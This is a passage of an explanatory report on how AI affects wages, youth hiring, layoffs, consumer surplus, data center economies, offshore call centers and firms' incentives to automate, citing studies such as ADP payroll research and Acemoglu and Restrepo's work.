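The study's upper limit on pass-through depends on how much time the chatbots saved. If they saved 10 percent, a raise of under 2 percent means workers received less than a fifth of the gain. If they saved only 3 percent, workers could have received up to two-thirds of the gain without the study detecting it.

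The results for particular groups are therefore more informative than the average. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, since retitled, found no effect even among people who used chatbots intensively or reported large gains from them. It also found none in occupations with flexible pay, where raises should have come soonest if slow salary reviews were the main obstacle.

Chatbots did change what people worked on. Employers gave staff new tasks, such as using AI to produce content, overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks raise demand for labor. These tasks haven't yet raised pay, perhaps because they take up few hours, or because many people can learn to oversee a chatbot. Some adopters also moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, but too few to affect average earnings.

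Humlum and Vestergaard compare the delay to a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow noticed in 1987, when computers were spreading through offices but barely showing up in productivity statistics. That is a reason to expect pay to rise later, but not a guarantee. Their results also come from before companies had agents that could finish a day's work unaided. Unions negotiate pay for most Danish workers, which could win them more of the gains than Americans get or could slow raises for everyone.

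In contrast, the US paper *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose notably in the occupations most exposed to language models, and that pay changed more than employment.

However, an occupation's average pay can rise without anybody getting a raise. If three experienced workers earn $1,500 a week and a junior earns $900, the average is $1,350. If the junior leaves and the company doesn't hire another, the average rises 11 percent to $1,500. This could distort the US figures a good deal if companies have been hiring fewer juniors, as they seem to have been.

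### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks. Software development and customer service were among the most exposed.

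They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The number of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There was no similar gap among experienced workers.

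The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they pushed more out. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this was at least as true in highly exposed occupations as in others.

Pay changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, whatever their age. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed, so some gains or losses could be missing from the records.

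The study also tests whether employment growth varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to measure how often people delegated an occupation's tasks to Claude and how often they worked through them with it. In occupations where delegated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Collaborative use had no clear link to young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with employment growth about 2.4 percentage points higher.

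This is some of the most direct evidence for the premise that augmentation spreads gains more widely than automation. It is still indirect, because the data cover conversations with Claude, not employers' decisions. The tasks people find easiest to delegate may also be ones companies were already cutting back for other reasons.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns but do not claim to prove that AI caused them. Other things also changed around that time. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. More people worked from home, which can make beginners harder to train and so make employers less willing to hire them.

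The researchers checked these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for one factor at a time. The figures below are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
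| Remote work in job ads | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates seem to explain very little of the gap. The occupations they affect most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected hiring in offices.

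Over-hiring is harder to rule out. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms changed it only a little, but many other kinds of exposed occupations had also boomed in the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took employment below its pre-pandemic level. If the fall were only a correction for over-hiring, it should have stopped in late 2022.

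Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job ads, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and hiring. But in the payroll records, remote work accounts for little of it, and young people also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, halving the gap. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true figure could be zero. Young graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Among occupations where few workers have degrees, the most exposed still shrank while the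 least exposed grew, so education can't be the full explanation.

The gap may also be smaller across the country than at ADP's clients, which tend to be larger than average. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll records. The two sources are close in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which accounts for some of the difference. Some young people may also have found similar work at smaller firms.

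Tucker, of the Census Bureau, found the same pattern in government employment records, which are much more complete than ADP's. The working paper introduced in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* found no systematic rise in unemployment among people in exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, according to TechInformed. The two results are compatible because unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

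Sceptics have good reasons to question how much of the gap AI caused. Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature. The gap itself is harder to doubt, at least in white-collar industries, where both the payroll records and the government survey show it.

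### Hiring plans at 58 companies

The interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* show how a company can need fewer people without firing anyone. Anthropic reported few layoffs but reduced hiring among the 58 customers it studied, all of them in the United States. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, gives the counts:

- Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI.
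- Ten were hiring more, mainly to roll out the tools.
- Two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from companies that didn't replace people who resigned. One company used an agent to check documents for compliance with its rules and cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent. At another, executives had started using AI to query the databases themselves, and the company concluded that it no longer needed junior analysts.

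Layoff counts also miss outsourced workers, who were never on the company's payroll. Huxiu reports that nine of the companies had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors in other countries were especially likely to lose work.

The interviews also give a rough idea of who benefits first. Huxiu says that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees. Only 1 percent gave people more rest. Employees may eventually benefit from more of these uses, because higher output can pay for raises or new jobs. According to Faisal, about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended work the companies already did, and the other half improved products or created new ones. New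 products are more promising for workers, as with the tax firm whose accountants started advising small businesses.

Anthropic picked these companies to cover a wide range of businesses, not to represent the economy. Even if it had picked them at random, a sample of 58 would give the two-thirds figure a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. Companies that tried Claude and gave up on it aren't customers, so the sample probably overstates how much AI affects a typical employer. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting few layoffs, and managers may not volunteer that they have fired people.

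But what the customers described fits the payroll records, which come from a different source. It also fits what companies tell their shareholders. In October the finance chief of ServiceNow, a software company, told investors that because of greater efficiency "we're able to not hire as many people", Neely reports. The interviews are most useful for explaining how hiring slows, since payroll databases don't record why a manager decided not to advertise a job.

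### Growth that comes from rivals

A company that grows after adopting AI may have taken customers from competitors, so its growth alone doesn't show that AI creates jobs overall.

One startup told Anthropic's interviewers that it would need four times as many employees without AI. Suppose a startup like this has 25 employees doing work that would take 100 without AI. If all its customers are new to the market, it has created 25 jobs. If they all came from an older competitor, which cuts 100 jobs as a result, the startup still reports 25 new jobs, but the industry has a net loss of 75.

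Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't makes the problem worse. In this example, the company that used AI grew and the one that didn't shrank, so a researcher who compared them could conclude that AI protects jobs. To find out what happened to workers, the researcher would have to count everyone in the industry, including people who had worked at companies that closed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention other difficulties with such comparisons. Companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those already doing well may be more likely to adopt it. Researchers often have poor measures of adoption. A company may also stop hiring in anticipation of AI, before it has bought anything. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no change in recorded hours at workplaces, so adoption had not produced a visible expansion there by late 2024.

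### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Layoff announcements are more alarming. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts them every month. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these, or 28 percent, to AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) puts the number of cuts attributed to AI from January to November at 142,393, which was 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

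Over the same period, announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 percent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Together, these figures imply that cuts attributed to AI more than doubled while cuts for other reasons fell by about half. Some of this shift is probably real, but some may be relabeling, since blaming AI makes a chief executive sound more forward-looking than blaming weak sales.

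The monthly numbers are too erratic to measure changes in what AI can do. November's figure was more than 16 times October's. The count mostly depends on when a few large companies announce their plans, and some of those plans take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to reduce its product supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The mix of companies citing AI did change in November. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that publishes the count, said they included makers of consumer products and insurers, not just technology companies.

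Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast want employers that cite AI for job cuts to name the work it changes. This is a sensible test, because a company that has automated its invoices can say so, while one that mentions only "efficiency" may be cutting costs for reasons unrelated to AI.

Official statistics show that US employers added 165,000 jobs in October (Blake, *List of companies laying off employees in December*, 2026) but cut 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4 percent.

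Companies usually carry out cuts some time after announcing them, so November's AI announcements are not a good explanation for that month's weak figure. Even if employers carried out all 142,393 AI-related cuts announced this year, they would remove less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. But announcements leave out jobs that companies never advertise, which seem to be the larger effect so far.

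### How much AI could explain nationally

A large effect on young workers can be almost invisible in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the workers in ADP's records, and about 57 percent of them were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment there fell 21 percentage points behind that of young people in other jobs. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the shortfall would be at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). That would be easy to miss in a growing economy because it built up over three and a half years, and employers may have filled some of it with older workers.

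Pay is harder to judge because prices have been rising quickly. The price index based on consumer spending rose 3.8 percent in the year to October. If output per hour grows by 2 percent while prices rise that fast, hourly pay has to rise by about 5.9 percent (1.02 × 1.038 = 1.059) to keep the labor share constant.

The same identity can be used to estimate how AI might affect that share. Suppose AI lets a third of workers produce 6 percent more per hour, which raises output per hour across the economy by about 2 percent. If none of this gain reaches workers' pay, a labor share of 52 percent falls to 51 percent. If half of it does, the share falls to about 51.5 percent. The labor share fell by 6 points in recent decades, starting long before chatbots, so another point would be a sizable addition. It would also be hard to attribute to AI, because a good year for profits can lower the share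 by a similar amount.

Economists have often misjudged effects like these. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* notes that a prominent estimate classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. Studies still conflict on whether industrial robots reduced employment, and economists still debate how many jobs the United States lost to Chinese imports.

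Researchers should have better data on AI now that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) has begun updating the main results of the payroll study every month. If the gap spreads to workers in their thirties, or starts to show up in base pay, they could know within weeks. Finding out why will take longer, because ADP keeps its clients' names confidential, so researchers can't match a firm's hiring to its use of AI.

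## Whether the gains reach consumers, local communities and poorer countries

AI also affects people as customers, neighbors and citizens, which payroll records don't measure. Someone who has never worked for a company that uses AI may still pay less for such a company's products or use a chatbot for free. They may live near a data center (a building full of computers that run AI and other online services) or in a country where call centers are a major employer. In this wider sense, gains are broadly shared if most people get lower prices or useful free services, if more than a handful of places gain work and tax revenue, and if people in poorer countries can use AI to earn more.

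### What a free chatbot is worth

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Suppose Ana would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot, Ben $20 and Carla $5.

| | Price of $10 a month | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Ana and Ben | All three |
| Consumer surplus | $50 | $75 |
| Spending that counts toward GDP | $20 | $0 |

When the chatbot becomes free, the three are $25 a month better off, but gross domestic product (GDP) falls by $20. GDP values what a country produces at market prices, so it misses most of the benefit of a service that people don't pay for.

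In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked Americans who use AI chatbots whether they would give them all up for a month for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user needed $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million adult users, the total value to users comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

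Companies seem to collect much less than this from consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, which excludes sales to businesses.

The surplus is spread very unevenly among users. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less, while 12 percent of respondents turned down the highest offer. If each of those who refused is counted at $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average, so about one user in eight gets nearly half the surplus. Some of them would presumably have refused much more than $500, which would make the total too low. But the offers were hypothetical, and people may accept lower offers when the money is real.

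The survey may also overstate what users gain as a group. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. A job applicant, for example, might demand $200 to give up AI for a month because rival applicants would still have it, but might lose very little if everyone gave it up together.

Free chatbots save people time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used Americans' web browsing data to study ChatGPT, and found that it made productive online tasks more efficient and left people more time for leisure. Younger and richer households were more likely to adopt it.

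People can also gain from AI through lower prices for other things, as the tax firm's clients did when its rivals bought the same tool. But customers don't always gain, even when the AI works for them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models software agents that shop for people. The agents find products their owners would have missed, but sellers change their prices in response, and in some cases customers end up worse off overall.

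A user can't pay rent with $124.50 of consumer surplus. The surplus frees up cash only when the chatbot replaces something the user used to buy. If it replaces a $40 tutoring session, the user has $40 more for rent, but the tutor earns $40 less. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the general point that consumer surplus and income are not interchangeable.

The surplus is also small compared with what people earn. US national income is more than $25 trillion a year, so each percentage point of the labor share is worth over $250 billion. Free services benefit many people, but if AI lowered the labor share by one point, workers would miss out on more pay than all American users now gain from chatbots.

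### Jobs near data centers

A data center employs far more people during construction than afterward. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), found that about 1,500 workers may be on site at the height of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. Once built, a typical data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. The industry supports about 74,000 jobs in the state, but George Mason University (2026) notes that about 59,000 of these are temporary construction jobs.

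Researchers disagree about how many other local jobs data centers create. In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, Yue and Zeng (2026) describe their study comparing counties that got their first data center with similar counties that had none. In metropolitan counties, employment eventually rose by about 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent, while less populous counties gained almost nothing. Cities already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, so more of the money stays there.

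Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes research by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright that found much smaller effects. A typical county gained about 100 to 200 jobs from its first large data center. By comparison, a gain of 4.1 percent would be 4,100 jobs in a county with 100,000. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

The choice of comparison probably explains much of this gap. Companies tend to build data centers in places that are already growing, so counties without one may not show how counties with one would have done otherwise. Bahar and Wright compared places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. There were only 52 canceled projects, and some may have failed for reasons that also hurt the local economy, such as a shortage of power. That would inflate the estimated gains from data centers,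 but the estimates were still small.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted data center growth in each US county from how close the county was to long-distance fiber-optic cables and how many college-educated city residents it had in 1980. Between 1995 and 2020, data center growth raised employment, incomes and house prices. Construction jobs increased most at first, while jobs in data processing lasted longer.

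All three studies found some growth in local employment. The case for a large, lasting effect is strongest in cities, which needed the help least. Higher house prices also make owners wealthier, while renters may have to pay more out of unchanged wages.

### Whether the tax breaks pay for themselves

Tax revenue is a better reason to want a data center than jobs are. In the five Virginia localities with mature data center markets, JLARC found that the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. Poorer areas could benefit from this money, but many of them lack the power supply or the large, flat sites that companies look for.

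To attract data centers, Virginia exempts their servers and other equipment from sales tax. The exemption saved companies $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The companies reported 9,395 direct jobs that year, so the exemption cost about $207,000 per job.

Over fiscal 2024 and 2025 together, the exemption was worth $3.2 billion. The state estimates that the same companies' investments and jobs will bring in $5.3 billion in other state and local taxes over five years. Without the exemption, governments would collect both amounts, or about $8.6 billion, but only from the data centers that still came. If *f* is the share of investment that came because of the exemption, governments gain from it when

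5.3 > (1 − f) × 8.6

That is true if *f* is above about 38 percent. The state assumes 90 percent, JLARC's 2019 estimate. Bahar and Wright give a reason to doubt such a high figure. They find that state incentives are only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties where the largest technology companies build for their own use. They also find that these companies choose sites mainly for their power, land and fiber-optic connections.

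Both could be partly right, because most of the states that compete with Virginia offer similar exemptions. A company choosing between two equally good sites could easily pick one over the other to save a few percent. But if every state ended its exemption at once, most of the data centers would still have to be built somewhere, and the states would collect the tax.

About $3.6 billion of the $5.3 billion goes to local governments, mainly through property taxes, while most of the lost sales tax would have gone to the state. A county with many data centers can therefore gain while people elsewhere in Virginia help cover the lost state revenue. The estimate leaves out any incentives that local governments offered.

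Other states have underestimated what their tax exemptions would cost. Bloomberg Government's *Data centers won billions in tax breaks* reports that Texas expected to lose $130 million in fiscal 2025 but lost over $1 billion. Fourteen states don't disclose the cost, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling these exemptions subsidies. Its *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax and should treat servers the same way. This is a reasonable principle for designing a tax, but it doesn't help a state decide whether it can afford to lose the revenue.

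### Electricity bills and water

A new data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $60 million a year on power plants and lines, plus 6 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour (kWh), and sells 1 billion kWh. It has to charge 12 cents per kWh to cover its costs. A data center then buys another 250 million kWh. If the utility has spare capacity, it can spread the $60 million over more sales, and the price falls to 10.8 cents. If it has to spend another $30 million a year on plants and lines, the price rises to 13.2 cents.

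The first case may describe the recent past. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average US household's electricity rate by about 6 percent. To separate cause from effect, they used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers would grow. Today's electricity prices can't have influenced that plan, but it predicts data center growth only weakly and could be related to prices in other ways. Two of the three researchers work at an institute with close ties to the power industry.

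Among local studies, however, Yue and Zeng found that electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened, in places where they could isolate the effect. Alvarez and colleagues also found higher prices. A state's average price can fall while prices rise near the data centers, so the state and local results may not contradict each other.

The second case looks more likely from now on. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result. Brookings reports that power supply costs on the PJM grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The data centers' share comes to about $125 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. In Virginia, JLARC found that data centers were paying their full share of current costs, but it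 expected new power plants and lines to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

In July 2026 Virginia began taxing data centers 1.1 cents per kWh, and it refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, according to George Mason University. The tax recovers less than a third of what the data centers' sales tax exemption cost the state in fiscal 2025.

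Water is usually a smaller problem than electricity. Most Virginia data centers use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more. A later version of the study by Alvarez and colleagues found a lasting increase in public water withdrawals in counties where data centers grew. A cluster of data centers could noticeably affect the water supply even where a single one doesn't, especially in dry areas, and the growth that comes with them also uses water.

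### When one place loses many jobs

Data centers usually won't be built in the places that lose office work. Those job losses will also be harder to recover from if they are concentrated in a few places. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, and every town has 100 suitable vacancies. If the losses are spread evenly over 100 towns, ten people in each town compete for 100 vacancies, and most will soon find work. If all 1,000 live in the same town, at least 900 will still be looking after every vacancy there is filled.

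In the second town, restaurants and shops lose customers, so some of their staff lose their jobs too. House prices fall, which makes it harder for owners to sell and move away. The town collects less tax but still has to run its schools and repair its roads.

Research on factory towns supports this account. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas whose factories competed with Chinese imports. Wages and labor force participation stayed low and unemployment stayed high for at least a decade. Few people moved away, although economists often assume that workers move to where the jobs are.

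AI could add to the damage because money that companies spend on it instead of local wages may leave the area. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a local economy in which workers spend some of their wages on other businesses' services, while AI fees go to a distant supplier. If a company replaces $1 million of local pay with $300,000 of AI services, it may save $700,000, but local businesses lose whatever its workers used to spend with them. The paper models this effect but doesn't measure it, and lower prices or reinvested profits could offset some of the loss.

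Many of the office jobs most exposed to AI are spread across large cities, which should make the job losses easier to absorb than those from factory closures. Call centers are more worrying because so many are in a few countries and cities.

### Call centers around the world

For years, people in poorer countries could get into office work by answering phones for foreign companies. That opportunity now seems to be shrinking. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not done so in any quarter since at least 2009.

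Call center jobs began to decline in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, they grew about as fast as other office jobs until ChatGPT launched. Since then, their numbers have stalled or shrunk while other office jobs have kept growing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI is part of the cause.

Most of the people who leave don't move up. Only 10.8 percent of those who change jobs reach technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

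Meanwhile, Philippine contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The two reports are compatible because the Philippine figure includes back-office work as well as call centers and stops in 2025, while Revelio's covers the whole world and runs into 2026. The Philippines could also be gaining a larger share of a shrinking business.

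AI may have had an effect even though employment has grown. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied let workers resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. If every Philippine firm got a similar gain, the industry would need about 19 percent more work to increase its staff by 3.7 percent, as it did in 2025 (1.15 × 1.037 ≈ 1.19). It could win that much new work for a while, but probably not forever.

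The industry, including information technology, once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The economist JC Punongbayan writes in the Straits Times that the cut looks partly like a correction of an ambitious target. But the industry association's strategy has also shifted from adding staff toward AI skills and more valuable services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue is still rising while job growth slows.

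AI isn't the only danger to these jobs. Jamaica's outsourcing industry has lost a third of its jobs in two years, but its leaders blame low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). US politicians have proposed measures to bring call center work home, which could hurt the Philippines even if AI doesn't.

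AI could also help offshore workers compete. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. This fits the earlier finding that the support assistant made Filipino workers' English more like a native speaker's. AI would help these workers most while companies still want a person to handle calls.

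### Whether cheap access is enough

People in poorer countries can also gain by using AI themselves, but people in richer countries still use it more. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Microsoft found a narrower gap when it estimated how many people used any generative AI in late 2025, at about 25 percent of working-age people in the richer Global North and 14 percent in the Global South. Counting people narrows the gap because someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who uses AI all day.

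Price explains part of this. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.4 percent of a $5,000 monthly income, but 10 percent of a $200 one. Free versions remove that obstacle but usually have tighter limits. They still require a device, electricity and an internet connection, and about a quarter of the world's people were offline in 2025. Models also tend to work less well in languages with little written material online.

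Optimists argue that cheap access to AI is itself a way of sharing its benefits broadly. Giving another person access to a chatbot costs almost nothing compared with providing a doctor or a teacher, and a farmer can use the same chatbot as a banker. Someone with no lawyer nearby may gain more from a mediocre legal answer than someone who already has a good lawyer. GDP would miss most of these gains, so poor countries could be benefiting more than their statistics show.

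Skeptics argue that advice is worth little to people who can't act on it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells two tailors that a second sewing machine would cost $300 and earn each of them $50 a month. The tailor with savings buys the machine and recovers the cost in six months. The other has no savings and can't get a loan, so gains nothing from the advice. Skill matters too, as in the Kenyan trial, where stronger businesses seemed to gain from an AI adviser and weaker ones lost.

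Building data centers in poorer countries won't necessarily close this gap. *Data Centers* (2026) cites a Brazilian estimate that a large AI data center would cost about 25 billion reais and support about 12,560 jobs during construction but only 1,860 permanent ones, or more than 13 million reais per permanent job. The estimate comes from a study that a data center company helped commission. *Data Centers* argues that people should also count the jobs that computing makes possible elsewhere, but those jobs may be in another country, since customers don't have to be near the computers.

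Cheap access to AI clearly helps when a person only needs an answer, such as a translation or an explanation of a medical letter. The skeptics are more persuasive about income, because earning more usually takes equipment, customers and skills as well as information. A tailor without savings, for example, would probably earn more with a $300 loan than with a better chatbot.

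## Why firms may automate too much, and whether policy can steer them

How much people can earn with AI depends partly on which tools companies build and buy. A company that replaces a worker with software counts the wages it saves but not the income the worker loses. The decision can still be good for society, because someone gains the savings and the worker may soon be producing something else. Economists call such a decision a market failure only when prices lead companies to choices that leave society as a whole worse off.

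Acemoglu and colleagues think companies are using AI to automate too much, though they acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much investment goes into each kind of tool. Their case therefore depends on the reasons companies might have to do so. Some jobs pay more than workers could get elsewhere, taxes may favor software, developers keep selling what they already know how to sell, and AI researchers want to build machines that match people.

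### Automating a job because it pays well

A worker earns what economists call a rent when their job pays more than they could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays extra so that people work hard to keep their jobs. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows how rents can lead a company to install a machine that wastes resources.

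Take a forklift driver who earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere. A machine could do the job for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by switching, while the driver moves to the other job and loses $10. Together they are $5 an hour worse off, because the company has spent $25 on a machine to free a person for work worth $20. With *b* for the driver's outside option, *m* for the cost of the machine and *w* for the wage, automation is wasteful when

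b < m < w

This argument holds only if the extra $10 is a rent. It isn't a rent if the driver has a rare skill that other employers would also pay $30 for, or if the job is dangerous and the $10 compensates for a risk that the machine removes.

The problem also arises only if the company and the driver can't agree on a lower wage. At $24 an hour, the company would spend less than on the machine, and the driver would earn more than in the other job. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that the problem disappears if employers and workers can always make such deals. But a national union contract may set the wage, and an employer who pays extra to motivate workers would lose that benefit by cutting the extra pay.

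Acemoglu and Restrepo used US data from 1980 to 2016 to study whether machines replace people in high-rent jobs, which pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. They identified these jobs by their higher pay for similar workers, the pay people lost when laid off, and low quit rates. Groups more exposed to automation moved out of these jobs faster than other workers. On average, automation displaced people from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives.

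Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised US productivity by about 3 percent over those 36 years, but that replacing people in high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of the gain. The evidence that people moved out of these jobs is stronger than the estimate of how much productivity was lost. That estimate comes from a model in which rents stay fixed, and any skill the researchers couldn't measure would look like a rent. The data also end before companies had language models.

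Employers can use AI to remove rents without automating anything. Suppose a company pays $30 an hour instead of $20 so that workers have something to lose if it catches them slacking. Monitoring software that costs $3 an hour might catch enough of them that the company can cut pay to $20. The company gains $7 an hour and its workers lose $10, but output does not rise. Acemoglu and colleagues consider intrusive monitoring far more harmful than automation.

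A union that wins higher pay but no say over technology gives the employer a stronger reason to automate, which complicates the hope that unions will steer AI.

### The tax on a $50,000 task

Taxes could also distort a firm's decision to automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the effective US tax rate is 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labor, while the rate on software and equipment was 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

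The gap between taxes on labor and taxes on software and equipment is wider under current law. OECD's *Effective tax rates on labour income in 2025* puts taxes on a single American with average pay at 30 percent of what the employer spends on that worker. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that a law passed that year cut the marginal effective rate on a corporation's new off-the-shelf software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent, and on equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent.

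These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tax on labor applies to the whole cost of employing someone, while the tax on software applies only to what investors earn after depreciation.

Imagine a task that costs an employer $50,000 a year when a worker does it. At 30 percent, the government gets $15,000 and the worker takes home $35,000. Software that costs $120,000 could do the same task. It loses a third of its price, or $40,000, in a year, and investors want a return of 7 percent after tax, or $8,400. If *t* is the tax rate on the return, the software costs

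$40,000 + $8,400 ÷ (1 − t)

| Tax rate on the return | Yearly cost of the software | Cheaper for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (current law) | $48,554 | Software |
| 5% (after the 2017 law) | $48,842 | Software |
| 10% (2010s) | $49,333 | Software |
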